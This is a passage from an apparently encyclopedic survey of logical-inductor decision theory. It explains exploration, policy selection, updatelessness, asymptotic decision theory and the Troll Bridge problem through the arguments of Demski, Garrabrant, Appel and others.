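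An agent that nearly always takes its top-rated action may not converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to whichever of two cities, Damascus or Aleppo, he expects it to choose. The agent survives only if it goes to the other one. If it leans towards either city, the other looks safer, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability one half. The agent never has this policy, because it nearly always chooses the city it rates higher, and it keeps switching which city that is.

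The theorem relies on enough exploration to make every estimate accurate. Bell and colleagues also prove that a weaker condition applies to an agent whose estimates are accurate only for actions it takes infinitely often: all the actions in its final policy must have the same expected reward. Always taking one box meets this condition because the policy contains only one action. An agent could therefore take one box forever because it has a false, low estimate for taking both. Garrabrant's rich trader could cause the same behaviour in a logical inductor agent that did not explore. The trader would bet that taking both boxes yields nothing, and the resulting false belief would lead the agent to earn about 9 per round.

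All these agents also ignore the effect of their current action on later predictions. Kosoy argues that if the predictor learns from past choices, an agent that cares enough about the future will take one box, because the predictor will fill that box once the agent has done so for long enough. Demski replies that this incentive disappears if the agent discounts future rewards steeply or expects no more such problems. Kosoy thinks a steeply discounting agent should take both boxes. Demski disagrees, because a predictor that can study the agent in advance may reward it, even in the first round, for predictably taking one box.

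### Predictors as effects

Self-knowledge does not explain why LICDT pays a perfect blackmailer or takes one box against a perfect predictor. For these cases, Demski proposed a rule he called the law of logical causality. If conditioning on an event changes the probability that an agent gives to its own action, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the action.

If a predictor foresees exploration, an agent that saw her prediction would learn whether it was about to explore and which action it would take. Under Demski's law, the agent must therefore treat the prediction as an effect of its action, even though the prediction comes first. The equal-power predictor knows nothing about the agent's action that the agent does not, so learning her prediction would leave the agent's probabilities unchanged. The law does not require the agent to treat that prediction as an effect. In XOR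 blackmail, once the agent has the letter, learning whether there was a disaster would tell it whether it will pay. The law therefore requires the agent to treat the disaster as an effect of refusing.

An agent that learns from exploration assumes that its exploratory actions are random, so it has little choice but to treat anything that varies with them as their effect, as in a randomized experiment. It cannot learn that something else predicted the outcome of the randomization. This inference gives good results in Newcomb's problem but bad results in XOR blackmail.

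The law does not assume that an agent always knows which action it will take. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors against a friend who uses the same inductor. If the agent began to favour rock, the friend would expect rock, and the agent would want to switch. It ends up balanced between the three actions and can give an accurate probability for each without knowing which one it will take. According to Demski, knowledge of this state of deliberation makes the agent's action uninformative about an equally informed friend.

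Demski suggested that ratifiability and the law together would make EDT and CDT give the same advice. He said the argument was far from watertight, and he did not find a precise version of the law.

### Fair decision problems

LIEDT and LICDT can still disagree if an action has a different payoff when the agent explores than when it chooses deliberately, as in the earlier example about running time. Demski regards such problems as unfair in a sense, because the payoff depends on how the agent came to act. An environment that could do this without limit could punish any decision theory.

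He therefore defines a decision problem as a rule that assigns a utility U_n to an agent A_n in each round n. Suppose that the probability of each action approaches a limit as n grows, and that another agent's action probabilities approach the same limits. The problem is fair if it meets two conditions:

- The expected utility given each action also approaches a limit, which is the same for both agents.
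- These limits stay the same if we also condition on the agent exploring.

A fair problem can depend on how probable an action is, but not on the reasoning behind it. Demski did not expect this definition to be especially good, partly because it uses the agent's own inductor to measure the action probabilities.

A fair problem is continuous if small changes in the limiting action probabilities cause only small changes in the limiting expected utilities. Such a problem has at least one equilibrium, a set of action probabilities under which every action the agent deliberately takes looks at least as good as the others. If LIEDT or LICDT converges in a continuous fair problem, it converges to an equilibrium. Demski left open whether either agent converges, and whether they might converge to different equilibria.

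His conjecture covers a narrower class of problems, in which the utility in round n depends only on the action and on the probabilities that P_n gives to the actions. The equal-power Newcomb problem belongs to this class, but XOR blackmail does not, because its utility also depends on the disaster. He conjectures that if a problem in this class is continuous, LIEDT and LICDT can converge to the same equilibria, meaning that if one of them converges to an equilibrium with some logical inductor, the other also converges to it with some, possibly different, logical inductor.

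There is a simple reason to expect this when an agent settles on one action. The agent then takes the other actions only while exploring, so LIEDT and LICDT use the same evidence to judge them. They could differ only about the action it usually takes, and fairness requires that action to be worth the same whether or not the agent is exploring. Demski thought a proof might not be hard, but he had proved only the much weaker convergence theorem for problems in which each action has a fixed utility.

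People also disagree about which problems an agent should have to solve. Kosoy doubted that agents should have to solve Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. According to the discussion under Finnveden's post, she had once joked about a "predictor" that is a single line of code that always defects, with a comment in the code that it defects only because it knows the agent will. Demski agreed that a predictor could be so weak that the agent should ignore it, but he still wanted agents to do well against weak predictors that learn.

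## Deciding from earlier beliefs, 2017 to 2018

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has enough extra computing power to work out the predictor's guess before acting. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes the computer scientist Gary Drescher's description of the problem and mentions a formal model by Slepnev, in which one program has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms.

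With a logical inductor, the predictor can use the prices of day n − 1 while the agent uses those of day n. If A_n = 1 means taking one box and A_n = 2 means taking both, the utility in dollars is

U_n = 10^6 · P_{n−1}(A_n = 1) + 10^3 · I(A_n = 2).

An agent that reliably takes one box gets about $1,000,000 per round, while one that reliably takes both gets about $1,000. But the agent can look up P_{n−1}(A_n = 1) before it acts, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever that probability is.

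Ordinary exploration leads the agent to the same conclusion. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds, choosing each action half the time, and otherwise takes one box. The predictor cannot foresee which rounds are exploratory, so she gives one-boxing a probability of about 0.995 in every round. The agent gets $995,000 when it takes one box and $996,000 when it explores and takes both, so it switches to taking both. The predictor's probability then falls to 0.005, and the agent ends up with about $6,000 per round. Its extra computing power does not help, because the agent only becomes more certain of the prediction, which it then treats as fixed.

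### Exploring before the predictor looks

The agent can let the predictor foresee its exploration by deciding earlier whether to explore. It uses an exploration sentence about the prices on some day k, long before day n. No efficient trader can predict on day k whether the sentence is true, but by day n − 1 the predictor has had time to compute the day-k prices and check the sentence. The agent also uses the day-k conditional expectations, E_k[U_n | A_n = a], to compare its possible actions on day n.

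The predictor now correctly predicts which action the agent will take when it explores, so the agent gets $1,000,000 when it explores by taking one box and $1,000 when it explores by taking both. The day-k expectations come to reflect these results, so the agent takes one box. The same change would help against the equal-power predictor, who can also look up the day-k prices.

This agent ignores everything the inductor learns between day k and day n. Suppose $10 is under one of two cups, and a calculation that finishes between those days reveals which. An agent that acts on P_n gets the $10 every time, whereas one that acts on P_k has to guess and averages $5.

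### Exploring into policies

Being predictable is also a disadvantage in some games. If an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma can foresee that the agent will cooperate, she can safely defect, so an agent that explores individual actions predictably will probably learn to defect. In *Predictable Exploration* (October 2017), Demski proposed exploring policies instead of individual actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy turns the agent's prediction about the other player into a probability of cooperating.

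His example is a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it assigns to the other player's cooperation. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q and NicerBot predicts this correctly. If we ignore NicerBot's small extra generosity and use the earlier payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator), the other player's expected payoff is

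2q² + 3q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + q.

She therefore does best by always cooperating. The extra generosity matters when two NicerBots meet, because each keeps raising its level of cooperation slightly above the other's until both cooperate. An agent that tried this policy predictably would see that it works well and adopt it even when not exploring.

Demski saw two weaknesses in this plan. LIEDT and LICDT would defect against NicerBot, because they treat its prediction as independent of their current action. A shrewder opponent might also defect against NicerBot and cooperate only when the agent tried an even more generous policy, giving up some utility now to teach the agent a policy that suits the opponent better.

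If the agent's inductor can predict which policy the agent will explore, it assigns the other policies probabilities near zero, and its expectations conditional on those policies can again be badly wrong. Demski's solution was to use two stages of the inductor, an early one that cannot predict the exploration and a later one that carries out the chosen policy.

### Policy selection

abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, worked out this two-stage method. (abramdemski is Demski's username.) A policy is now any program that takes the later prices P_n as input and returns an action. Let f be a slowly growing function, such as the logarithm, and let m = f(n). In round n, the agent does the following.

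1. It runs the inductor to day m.
2. For each policy p on a list, it calculates E_m[U_x | f(x) = m and the agent in round x follows p].
3. It selects the policy with the highest value, unless an exploration sentence about P_m is true, in which case it selects a policy pseudorandomly.
4. It runs the inductor to day n and takes the action that the selected policy returns for P_n.

If f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent in round 1,000,000 selects its policy on day 20. The number n may be too long to appear in any sentence the market trades that early, so step 2 concerns an unspecified round x among those with the same m. The policy can use sentences about the true n later.

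The list of policies grows with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly enough for a trader to find the policies with the highest estimates. If most estimates were inaccurate, the policy with the highest estimate would usually be overrated, and the trader could profit by betting against all the policies near the top.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the method works if the agent selects its policy early enough for the predictor to simulate the selection. A policy of computing the prediction and then taking both boxes earns $1,000, because the predictor foresees it, while a policy of taking one box earns $1,000,000. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever she thinks the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the best policy is to take one box with probability just above 95%, which earns $1,000,000 plus almost $50 on average.

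The policy can still use later knowledge where that is useful. For the two cups, the agent can select the policy "look under the cup that P_n favours" at the early stage, before it knows which cup that will be. In XOR blackmail, the agent compares paying with refusing at the early stage, before any letter has arrived. A policy of refusing does better on average, so the agent refuses even where LICDT would pay.

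In comments under *Predictable Exploration*, Demski argues that proof-based agents cannot easily copy this method. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if she finds a proof that the agent will take one box, using axioms stronger than the agent's. An agent that always stopped thinking early could prove that she would find such a proof, and would take one box. But an agent that had to decide whether to stop early would need to establish both that she could still prove what it does and that her conclusions are correct. Demski thinks a bounded version of Löb's theorem makes this very unlikely. A logical inductor can learn from a predictor's record that her predictions are reliable, without verifying her axioms, so there is probably a period when it has learned enough to choose a policy and she can still predict its choice.

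### Garrabrant's second obstacle

In all these methods, the agent chooses early so that it is predictable. In April 2017, Garrabrant had described a different reason to choose early, the second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The agent again chooses between a $5 and a $10 bill, but this time it knows a random bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that the predictor does not know. If b = 1, the agent also receives a large reward to the extent that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b = 0.

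Garrabrant makes the predictor far more powerful than the agent in every other respect. She has perfectly accurate beliefs about what the agent would do with either value of the bit, and she can foresee its exploration. If the large reward is $100, three policies give the following results.

| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
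| Take the $5 if b = 0 and the $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that knows the bit follows the worst of these three policies. When b = 0, there is no reward, so it takes the $10. When b = 1, the reward depends on what it would have done if b were 0, which it can no longer affect, so it takes the $10 again. If it did not know the bit, it would learn to take the $5 and average $55 per round, $45 more than it gets when it knows the bit.

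More experience does not correct this. In rounds with b = 0, the agent correctly learns from exploration that the $5 is worth five dollars and the $10 is worth ten. Taking the $5 in those rounds helps only through the predictor's expectations in rounds where b = 1, so no trader can make money by betting that the $5 pays more when b = 0. Garrabrant's rich trader misled its agent with a false belief about an untaken action, but this agent would lose the $45 even if all its beliefs about the consequences of its actions were correct.

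Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. A person who might someday have a secret may refuse to answer certain questions even when she has nothing to hide, so that her silence reveals nothing when she does. Poker players face the same problem, since how they play a weak hand affects what opponents infer when they hold a strong one. An agent in such a situation is also unstable. Before it learns the bit, it would like to commit itself to taking the $5 if b = 0, and it might rewrite its own code to do so.

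### No prior to return to

A Bayesian agent can avoid the loss by being updateless, which means choosing a policy from its earlier beliefs and not revising it after later observations. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over everything it might observe, and forms its later beliefs by conditioning this prior on its observations. The prior gives each value of the bit a probability of one half, so the agent can calculate the averages in the table and choose the policy worth $57.50.

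A logical inductor's prices change as traders gain and lose influence, so its prices on day n are not its day 1 prices conditioned on later theorems. On day 1, its prices are not sensible estimates for most of the computations it will later predict, so an agent using it has no initial distribution from which to evaluate policies.

Garrabrant hoped that a related construction would help. *Universal inductors* describes inductors that start without any theorems, learn about a theory only by conditioning on it, and have a genuine probability distribution at every stage. But *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why going back to such a distribution does not work. A universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in, not about the results of computations. The infinite string of digits of π has a shorter description than a string that follows π for a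 very long time and then departs from it. A powerful universal inductor that has seen a string beginning like π therefore expects the later digits of π, even if it has not been given the axioms of arithmetic.

Deciding from earlier beliefs matters in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Suppose a predictor looks at the 1,000th digit of π. If the digit is even, she asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid her had the digit been even. If the agent considers both cases equally likely, a policy of paying has an expected value of (10,000 − 100) / 2 = $4,950. An agent that already knows the digit is even expects paying only to lose it $100.

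Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* replaces the missing prior with an average over a sequence of problems. The agent estimates what each strategy on a finite list would have earned on average over all rounds so far, and it changes strategy only if another has done better by a fixed margin. If the sequence uses consecutive digits of π, the agent pays, because paying has the higher average. If the sequence includes only the rounds in which the digit is even, the agent refuses, although each request is the same. Somebody has to pick the sequence, much as they would a Bayesian agent's prior. The method also assumes a trustworthy source of statements about what other strategies would have earned.

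### How early is early enough?

Policy selection uses P_m in place of a prior. If the digit of π is too hard to compute by day m, P_m gives each parity a probability of about one half, and the agent selects a policy of paying. The same reasoning applies to Garrabrant's bit if the agent selects its policy before learning the bit.

However, the results depend on the choice of f. A slower f lets the agent act well in more problems of this kind, but the agent has to wait longer before its early-stage beliefs lead it to select sensible policies. If f is faster, those beliefs may already include the fact that the agent would have done better to ignore. In another of Demski's examples, an agent's creator will run it only if he predicts that it will plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but not existing is worse. Early selection leads the agent to plant flowers only if its early-stage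 beliefs do not yet include the fact that it exists. If the agent's axioms already imply its existence, no choice of f helps.

Demski offered no principle for choosing f and called the method "just a dirty trick". In a later comment under his post, the researcher Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that this only moves the trade-off to the first stage, which has either learned too little to choose sensibly or learned something it should have ignored. He argued that no general rule can identify the right moment without already knowing which information is harmful.

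Selecting a policy early also commits the agent to it. A good policy might include checking whether another would do better, but the method doesn't ensure this. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow without wanting to replace itself.

### Later knowledge that does not reveal the action

In February 2018, Nisan Stiennon tried a different way to combine early exploration with later knowledge. His agent decides on day k whether to explore. It evaluates the action it expects to take with its current beliefs. For actions that have very low probability under P_n, it uses the expectation under P_k, conditional on the agent taking them while exploring.

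He gives an example in which this goes wrong. He changes the utility in Agent Simulates Predictor by adding $1,000,000 if the agent takes both boxes and a sentence X is true. The predictor gives X a probability of one half, but the agent knows whether it is true. The intended policy is to take both boxes exactly when X is true, so the predictor expects one-boxing with probability one half. When X is false, the agent expects $500,000 from taking one box. To evaluate taking both, it uses P_k, under which X is still uncertain, and expects 1,000 + 500,000 = $501,000. It therefore takes both boxes, contrary to the intended policy.

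Stiennon's remedy keeps the early estimates of what follows from each action but weights them by the later probabilities of X:

E_n[U | A = a] = Σ_x E_k[U | A = a, exploring, X = x] · P_n(X = x | exploring).

When X is false, the agent now expects only $1,000 from taking both boxes, so it takes one. When X is true, it expects $1,501,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking one, so it takes both.

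The formula is safe only if X carries no information about which action the agent explores. Otherwise the later knowledge reveals the action and makes the other actions look impossible again. Stiennon therefore replaced X with a variable Y that was independent of the action but kept as much information about X as possible. He compared this to differential privacy, a technique for publishing facts from a dataset without revealing much about any individual in it.

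Stiennon claimed that, for a class of problems with predictors of various strengths, some logical inductor would make the agent do about as well as the best constant action. The proof sketch added a rich trader that always bet that the agent would take that action, so it relied on a self-fulfilling belief, this time a favourable one. He then withdrew the result in a comment. His construction made Y informative about X to someone who also knew the action, but Y needed to be informative by itself. The result also depended heavily on the choice of X, and including plenty of information in X was not enough. Even without these errors, someone would have had to give the agent both Y and a suitable k. He later designed a simplified environment for testing such counterfactuals.

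### Asymptotic decision theory

In asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from late 2016, an agent evaluates actions using hypotheses about how its utility depends on its strategy, rather than by conditioning on the actions. Each hypothesis, called an embedder, is a program F, possibly randomized, that takes a strategy s and returns a utility F(s) between 0 and 1. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the right embedder puts s in the agent's place and lets the predictor respond to s.

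Given a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies, the agent does the following in each round.

1. For each embedder F, it finds the strategy with the highest expected value of F(s).
2. It discards F if the expected value of F(ADT), the result of plugging in the agent itself, differs from the expected value of U_n by more than a small tolerance. This test is called the reality filter, and the tolerance shrinks to zero over time.
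3. Among the remaining embedders, it picks the one whose best strategy promises the most, and follows that strategy.

The agent does not need to explore. If an embedder overestimates a strategy's reward and the agent follows its recommendation, the agent receives less than predicted and eventually discards the embedder. A rich trader cannot keep undervaluing a strategy either, because the inductor can estimate and check the value of F(s) even if the agent never uses s, so bets about F(s) are not cancelled. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the right embedder assigns a value of $1,000,000 to always taking one box and $1,000 to always taking both (before rescaling), so an agent that uses it takes one box.

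ADT has more trouble when several embedders pass the reality filter. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Swerving is worth 0.8, going straight is worth 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash is worth 0. The agent plays against an identical copy of itself and considers two embedders. The "copy" embedder gives both drivers the strategy s. Under it, the best strategy is to swerve with probability 0.9, which is worth 0.81. The "delusion" embedder gives s to only one driver and leaves the other as the ADT agent. When s is the ADT agent itself, the two embedders are identical, so the filter cannot separate them.

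If the agent always followed the copy embedder, its opponent would swerve 90% of the time, and the delusion embedder would predict a payoff of 0.9 for going straight. The agent would then start going straight, but so would its opponent. In the stable outcome that researchers found, the agent uses the delusion embedder in about 10% of rounds and crashes in each of them. Both embedders then predict a payoff of 0.81, but the agent averages 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

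*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) adds a filter for this case. The filter compares the value of plugging in a strategy with the value of plugging in the agent itself, given that the agent chooses that strategy. The delusion embedder assigns a value of 0.81 to going straight, but whenever the agent goes straight, its copy does too, and the agent gets nothing. The filter multiplies each difference by the probability that the agent chooses the strategy. This keeps a good embedder from being excluded when a rich trader distorts the conditional expectation for a strategy the agent almost never chooses.

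With this filter, the post proves that the agent's average shortfall per round, compared with an agent that always uses the true embedder, goes to zero or below. The theorem has four assumptions about the true embedder, which must be on the finite list:

- It passes the reality filter.
- It passes the added filter, so that the causal and evidential ways of evaluating a strategy agree.
- The agent's expected utility matches its actual utility on average in the long run.
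- The same is true of the utility that the true embedder gives to its own recommended strategy.

The standard of comparison can be poor. Suppose a predictor foresees which of two boxes an agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. An agent that uses the true embedder cannot settle on either box, because the other would then look better, so it takes each about half the time and always finds its box empty. Someone else who always took the same box would average $500. An earlier claim that such an agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list was also false. In the counterexample, the agent must match the move of an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always making the same move is worth 1, whichever move it is, but the original version of the agent splits its choices equally between strategies of equal value, so it matches only half the time and averages 0.5.

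The list of embedders must also be finite, which is a serious restriction. Suppose an infinite list included, for each n, an embedder in which a button gives n electric shocks and then a reward on every later press. After any number of shocks, there would still be an embedder in which the next press gives a reward, so the agent would keep pressing. Slowly lengthening a finite list might prevent this, but *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* found no way to guarantee that the true embedder would keep passing the reality filter as the filter's tolerance shrank.

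## The Troll Bridge problem, 2018 to 2021

Most of the agents described so far need a way to keep the actions they reject from looking impossible. Proof-based agents use the chicken rule or a search order with the same effect, while LIEDT and LICDT explore. In the Troll Bridge problem, this safeguard harms the agent. Sam Eisenstat, who worked with Garrabrant and Demski, found the underlying argument, and the troll story is probably Benson-Tilsen's.

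An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the original version, the agent reasons in PA, and the only bad reason is that PA is inconsistent. The utilities are

U = +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent,

U = −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent,

U = 0 if the agent stays where it is.

Since almost everyone believes that PA is consistent, the agent could apparently just cross and get 10.

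### The argument line by line

Suppose the agent searches the outcomes from best to worst, like the agent Soares and Fallenstein describe. It first looks for a proof that crossing gives +10 or a proof that staying gives +10, then does the same for 0. It takes the action in the first proof it finds. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that PA proves C.
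2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its rule for evaluating actions, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing gives +10 or a proof that crossing gives 0.
4. U has only one value, so this proof and the proof of C together show that the agent does not cross. PA therefore proves that it does not cross.
5. PA can also verify the agent's successful search, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
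6. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can reproduce lines 1 to 6 from the code of the two programs, so it proves □C → C.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

PA also proves that staying gives 0. If PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing gives more, so it stays.

The order of the first two lines matters. An early write-up first assumed that the agent crosses, then applied Löb's theorem under that assumption. That step is not valid in general. Assuming first that PA proves C avoids the problem.

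Staying is a defensible choice for this agent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot establish that the bridge is safe. But the agent's reason for staying is much stranger than uncertainty about the outcome, because it is certain that if it crossed, the bridge would blow up and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which contains an early version of this problem, compares the faulty step with reasoning in Pearl's causal graphs. Line 3 reasons backwards from the action to the proof search. In a causal graph, one would instead cut the arrow from the proof search to the action. Nobody had a good logical equivalent of cutting the arrow.

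### Is the reasoning mistaken?

Some people find the agent's reasoning reasonable. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would amount to proving that PA is consistent, which PA can do only if it is inconsistent. An onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should therefore expect an explosion.

Demski replies that the agent has to choose, and that an inference suitable for an onlooker can be unsuitable for someone making a choice. He imagines a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides against it. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence about her skill and ignore its effect on the game.

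Demski later conceded part of the point. If a player has separate evidence that a move is bad, she can reasonably expect more mistakes after making it. The reasoning is circular only if the expected mistakes are her only reason for thinking the move is bad. Demski could imagine concluding that the proof-based agent has a separate reason to distrust crossing, since it can never prove that crossing is safe. He thought an agent that uses probabilities had no such reason.

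### An agent that can weigh risks

Now suppose the agent assigns probabilities, with 1 for whatever PA proves and 0 for whatever PA refutes. If an action has probability zero, the agent takes it, as under the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest conditional expectation, and stays if there is a tie. If the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero, the troll blows up the bridge.

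1. Suppose that PA proves C.
2. If crossing has a positive probability, its conditional expectation is −10. Staying is worth 0, so the agent does not cross.
3. If the agent does cross, it must therefore be because crossing had probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

Line 2 depends on the agent's rule for evaluating actions. The conditional expectation must agree with whatever PA has proved, so a proof of C is enough to keep the agent from crossing deliberately.

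Once PA has proved C, the agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, whatever probability it would otherwise have assigned to one. If it instead thought there was a 1% chance that it would cross for the bad reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The size of the loss makes no difference either, because line 2 only requires the explosion to be worse than staying. If the explosion were only 0.000001 worse than staying, the agent would still forgo the reward of 10 to avoid it.

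The agent resembles someone who gives up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, with the inconsistency in place of the lesion and the explosion in place of the cancer. Both treat their own action as if it were an observation and infer the hidden fault from it. Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". Self-knowledge can lead an EDT agent to smoke, but it does not help in Troll Bridge, because the agent reaches its conclusion by reasoning about its own code.

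Small changes to the agent can break the argument. For example, it fails if the agent crosses when there is a tie. But changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge after a tie makes the argument work again. Demski adds that it would be worrying enough if an agent's sensible behavior depended on such a detail.

### A troll that watches for exploration

Since exploration differs from the chicken rule only by degrees, the troll can punish it too. For an agent that uses a logical inductor, the troll reacts to the exploration sentence S_n:

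U_n = +10 if A_n = cross and S_n is false,

U_n = −10 if A_n = cross and S_n is true,

U_n = 0 if A_n = stay.

LICDT refuses to cross, because the bridge always blows up in the exploratory rounds by which it judges crossing.

LIEDT also counts deliberate crossings, so experience could support either choice. Suppose it explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it also crosses whenever it is not exploring, crossing is worth an average of (0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 10) / 0.995, or about 9.9. If it stays at those times instead, every crossing ends in an explosion, and crossing is worth −10.

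The Löbian argument could lead an agent that crosses the bridge to stop. Suppose that, before the agent acts in round n, a proof appears that crossing in that round gives −10, and the inductor believes it. The agent will then cross only if it is exploring, in which case the troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. According to Demski, LIEDT might cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then find this argument and stop. From then on, every exploratory crossing would confirm its belief that crossing gives −10.

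Demski did not publish the proof for logical inductors. It is harder than the proof for the probabilistic agent, because an inductor does not have to give a sentence probability 1 as soon as it is proved. The argument requires the agent to respond to a proof of C by lowering its conditional expectation for crossing, and to do so early enough to affect its choice. But the logical induction criterion by itself guarantees only that prices eventually become accurate.

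### Two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge

A troll can also defeat agents that do no logical reasoning. A reinforcement learning agent, for example, estimates the value of each action from past rewards. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever this agent crosses to explore, the agent may never learn to cross. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski uses two tests to explain why he does not count this as a real Troll Bridge.

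The first test is whether the agent is unable to cross whatever its initial beliefs. The reinforcement learning agent fails to cross only if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is low. If the estimate is high, it crosses deliberately in the first round, gets +10, and keeps crossing. Similarly, it would be understandable for an agent to stay because it had always thought PA was probably inconsistent. It is troubling if an agent refuses to cross even if it started out almost sure that PA was consistent.

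A stricter troll also punishes any crossing that a record of earlier safe crossings does not justify. No reinforcement learning agent can get past this troll, because it would need a safe crossing to begin the record. This version of the problem passes the first test but fails Demski's second, which is whether the agent still seems to have a way out. The agent has none here, and if it is punished every time it crosses, it is right to stop trying. In the original Troll Bridge, the agent could cross safely.

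### Appel's enforcer

Paul Christiano doubted the argument for logical inductors and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth traded to make the agent cross the bridge. Alex Appel took up the idea in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), where a safe crossing is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and an explosion is worth 0.

Appel first found that the standard algorithm makes it hard for a rich trader to hold down the price of a proved sentence. Buying a proved sentence below $1 carries no risk, so Budgeter lets even a poor trader buy as many shares as it can name, and that number can grow double-exponentially from day to day. The poor trader can wait for a proof of C, then place a bet large enough to outweigh all the other traders. A proof that crossing is bad then stops the agent from crossing, as the Löbian argument requires. Appel concluded only that the standard algorithm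 appears to allow this failure, but he thought failure probable for a variant in which a proved sentence immediately gets price 1.

This loophole also casts doubt on Garrabrant's rich trader in the 5-and-10 problem. If a proof of "A = 10 → U = 10" appears, a poor trader can use it to overwhelm the rich one, and the agent takes the $10. Appel therefore rejects the existing proof that different logical inductors can settle on different bills. But Appel strongly suspects that choosing the order in which proofs appear could make any given inductor settle on either bill. If so, the logical induction criterion still does not determine which bill the agent takes.

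To make an agent that passes Troll Bridge, Appel limits the number of shares a trader can buy or sell in a day, based on its budget and its past gains and losses. The result is not strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders could exploit it with rapidly growing bets on settled sentences. Appel argues that it still has all the good properties proved in *Logical Induction*, since those proofs can use traders whose bets stay within the limit.

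Appel then adds a rich trader called the enforcer, which starts trading once the inductor's estimate for staying has settled close to 0.5. It buys conditional contracts on a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and it would spend its whole budget before letting the price fall below 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer can afford this, crossing looks better than staying, and the agent crosses whenever it is not exploring.

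The enforcer should be able to afford it because its bets make money on average. With exploration in 1% of rounds, about 99.5% of crossings are safe, so a contract that costs 51 cents earns the enforcer an average of about 48 cents when the agent crosses, at the expense of the traders who sold it. If a proof of C appeared, these traders could not place bets large enough to overwhelm the enforcer. The agent would cross deliberately, and the bridge would stand. The step from "PA proves C" to C therefore fails, and so does the Löbian argument.

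The proof has a gap. Appel shows that the other traders are playing a losing game against the enforcer, but only conjectures that, with high probability, they will never become as rich as the enforcer. The result also assumes that news of safe crossings does not arrive later than news of explosions, since a long run of bad news could bankrupt the enforcer. Somebody also has to include the enforcer, which requires knowing that the agent ought to cross. Appel called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected a proper solution not to need exploration.

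Demski has a more general objection to solutions of this kind, which let the agent reason logically but loosely enough that a proof need not settle what it believes. Normally, making an agent's beliefs follow logic more closely improves them, because traders can make money from any gap between its beliefs and logic. Here, the same change would make the agent stop crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he compares the exception to telling the agent to "hang loose in this one case, would you?" He still thinks the approach is worth pursuing if someone can find a principled reason for the looseness, but he wants an agent that crosses while giving probability 1 to everything it has proved.

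The agent might instead try to avoid finding the argument, just as an agent using policy selection chooses its policy before it learns too much. But the argument is short, so the agent would have to stop thinking very early, when a logical inductor's beliefs are still poor.

### Is the problem unfair?

The troll that reacts to S_n is unfair by the definition Demski proposed in 2017, which requires an action to be worth the same whether or not the agent is exploring. One could therefore set aside this version of the problem as an environment designed to punish a particular kind of agent, but not the original version, where the utility depends only on the agent's action and a fact of arithmetic. In the original, a program that always crosses, without reasoning about anything, gets 10.

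Some advocates of proof-based decision theory call that version unfair too. They think the agent is right to treat the consistency of PA as depending on its action, and so makes no mistake. Demski agrees that the dispute depends on whether the agent is right about this. He does not expect real agents to meet many trolls, and he accepts that the problem may be too hard for any good theory to solve. He uses the problem to check what a theory of counterfactuals implies in a simple case, because real situations are too complicated to work through.

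Demski also accepts that some trolls would be unfair, such as one that blew up the bridge under anyone whose counterfactual expectations differed from their conditional expectations. EDT agents do not cross, and no other agent could cross safely, so there would be no right way to act. For the problem to be a fair test, an agent that crosses because it expects crossing to go well must be able to get across.

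Dropping the chicken rule would remove the troll's trigger, but it would also allow the spurious proofs that the rule was meant to block, which arise in far more ordinary problems. Demski prefers to reject the step from a proof that crossing is bad to the conclusion that the agent does not cross. This requires that the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing be able to stay high even if its conditional expectation falls to −10.

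## Counterfactual beliefs as a separate kind of bet, 2019 to 2021

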